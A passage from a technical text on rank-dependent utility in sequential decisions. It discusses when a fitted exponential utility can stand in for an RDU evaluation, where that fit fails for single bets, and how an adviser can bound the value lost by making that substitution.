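The imaginary lottery from Jeantet and Spanjaard's branch and bound doesn't depend on φ, so the adviser can compute it once and apply each new φ to it to get an upper bound. If the best stored plan comes close to this bound, the adviser doesn't need to search again. ERQDP needs another backward pass for each new φ because the pass uses φ to choose actions, although Mirzanejad and colleagues advertise fast sweeps over risk parameters.

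### When expected utility is close enough

A fitted expected utility is a good substitute when the person faces many small, independent risks and judges them together. Their total is then close to normal. Under RDU with linear utility and φ(p) = p², a normal return is worth its mean minus 0.56 standard deviations, so the hundred flips are worth about 4,150. An exponential utility with β = 0.00075 gives almost the same value, and in the example above it needs a thousandth as many updates as a table of running totals.

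The same fit fails for a single flip. Under RDU, one flip is worth ¼ × 200 − ¾ × 100 = −25, so the person refuses it. Under the fitted exponential utility, the flip is worth about 42, so the person would accept it.

No other utility function fully solves this problem. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would refuse one flip at every level of wealth she might reach. Then she would refuse the last of the hundred flips whatever happened before it, so she prefers 99 flips to 100. By the same argument she prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. An adviser who needs to match both choices, refusing one flip and accepting a hundred, has to use a different model.

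A utility function fitted to one problem can also lead to the wrong choice in another. In the tree with node D, a linear utility function reproduces the RDU plan of choosing B. If the other branch pays 50 instead of 100, the linear function still selects B, but A is now worth more under RDU (42.5 against 36.5). The fitted function is most reliable when new problems have stakes and odds similar to the old ones.

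Marthe and colleagues recommend the entropic policies for someone who cares about VaR or CVaR when rewards vary finely and returns have thin tails. Their approximation is tighter under these conditions, and a table of running totals would be largest. The approximation is less suitable when there are a few large risks, or when a rare disaster dominates the worst fraction of outcomes.

An adviser can bound how much value is lost by substituting the expected-utility plan. The adviser computes the plan's return distribution, uses it to find the plan's value under the person's own φ, and compares that value with the upper bound from the imaginary lottery. In the tree with node D, the value is 64 and the bound is 78.4, so the adviser knows that the plan is at most 14.4 below the best one, although here it is in fact optimal.
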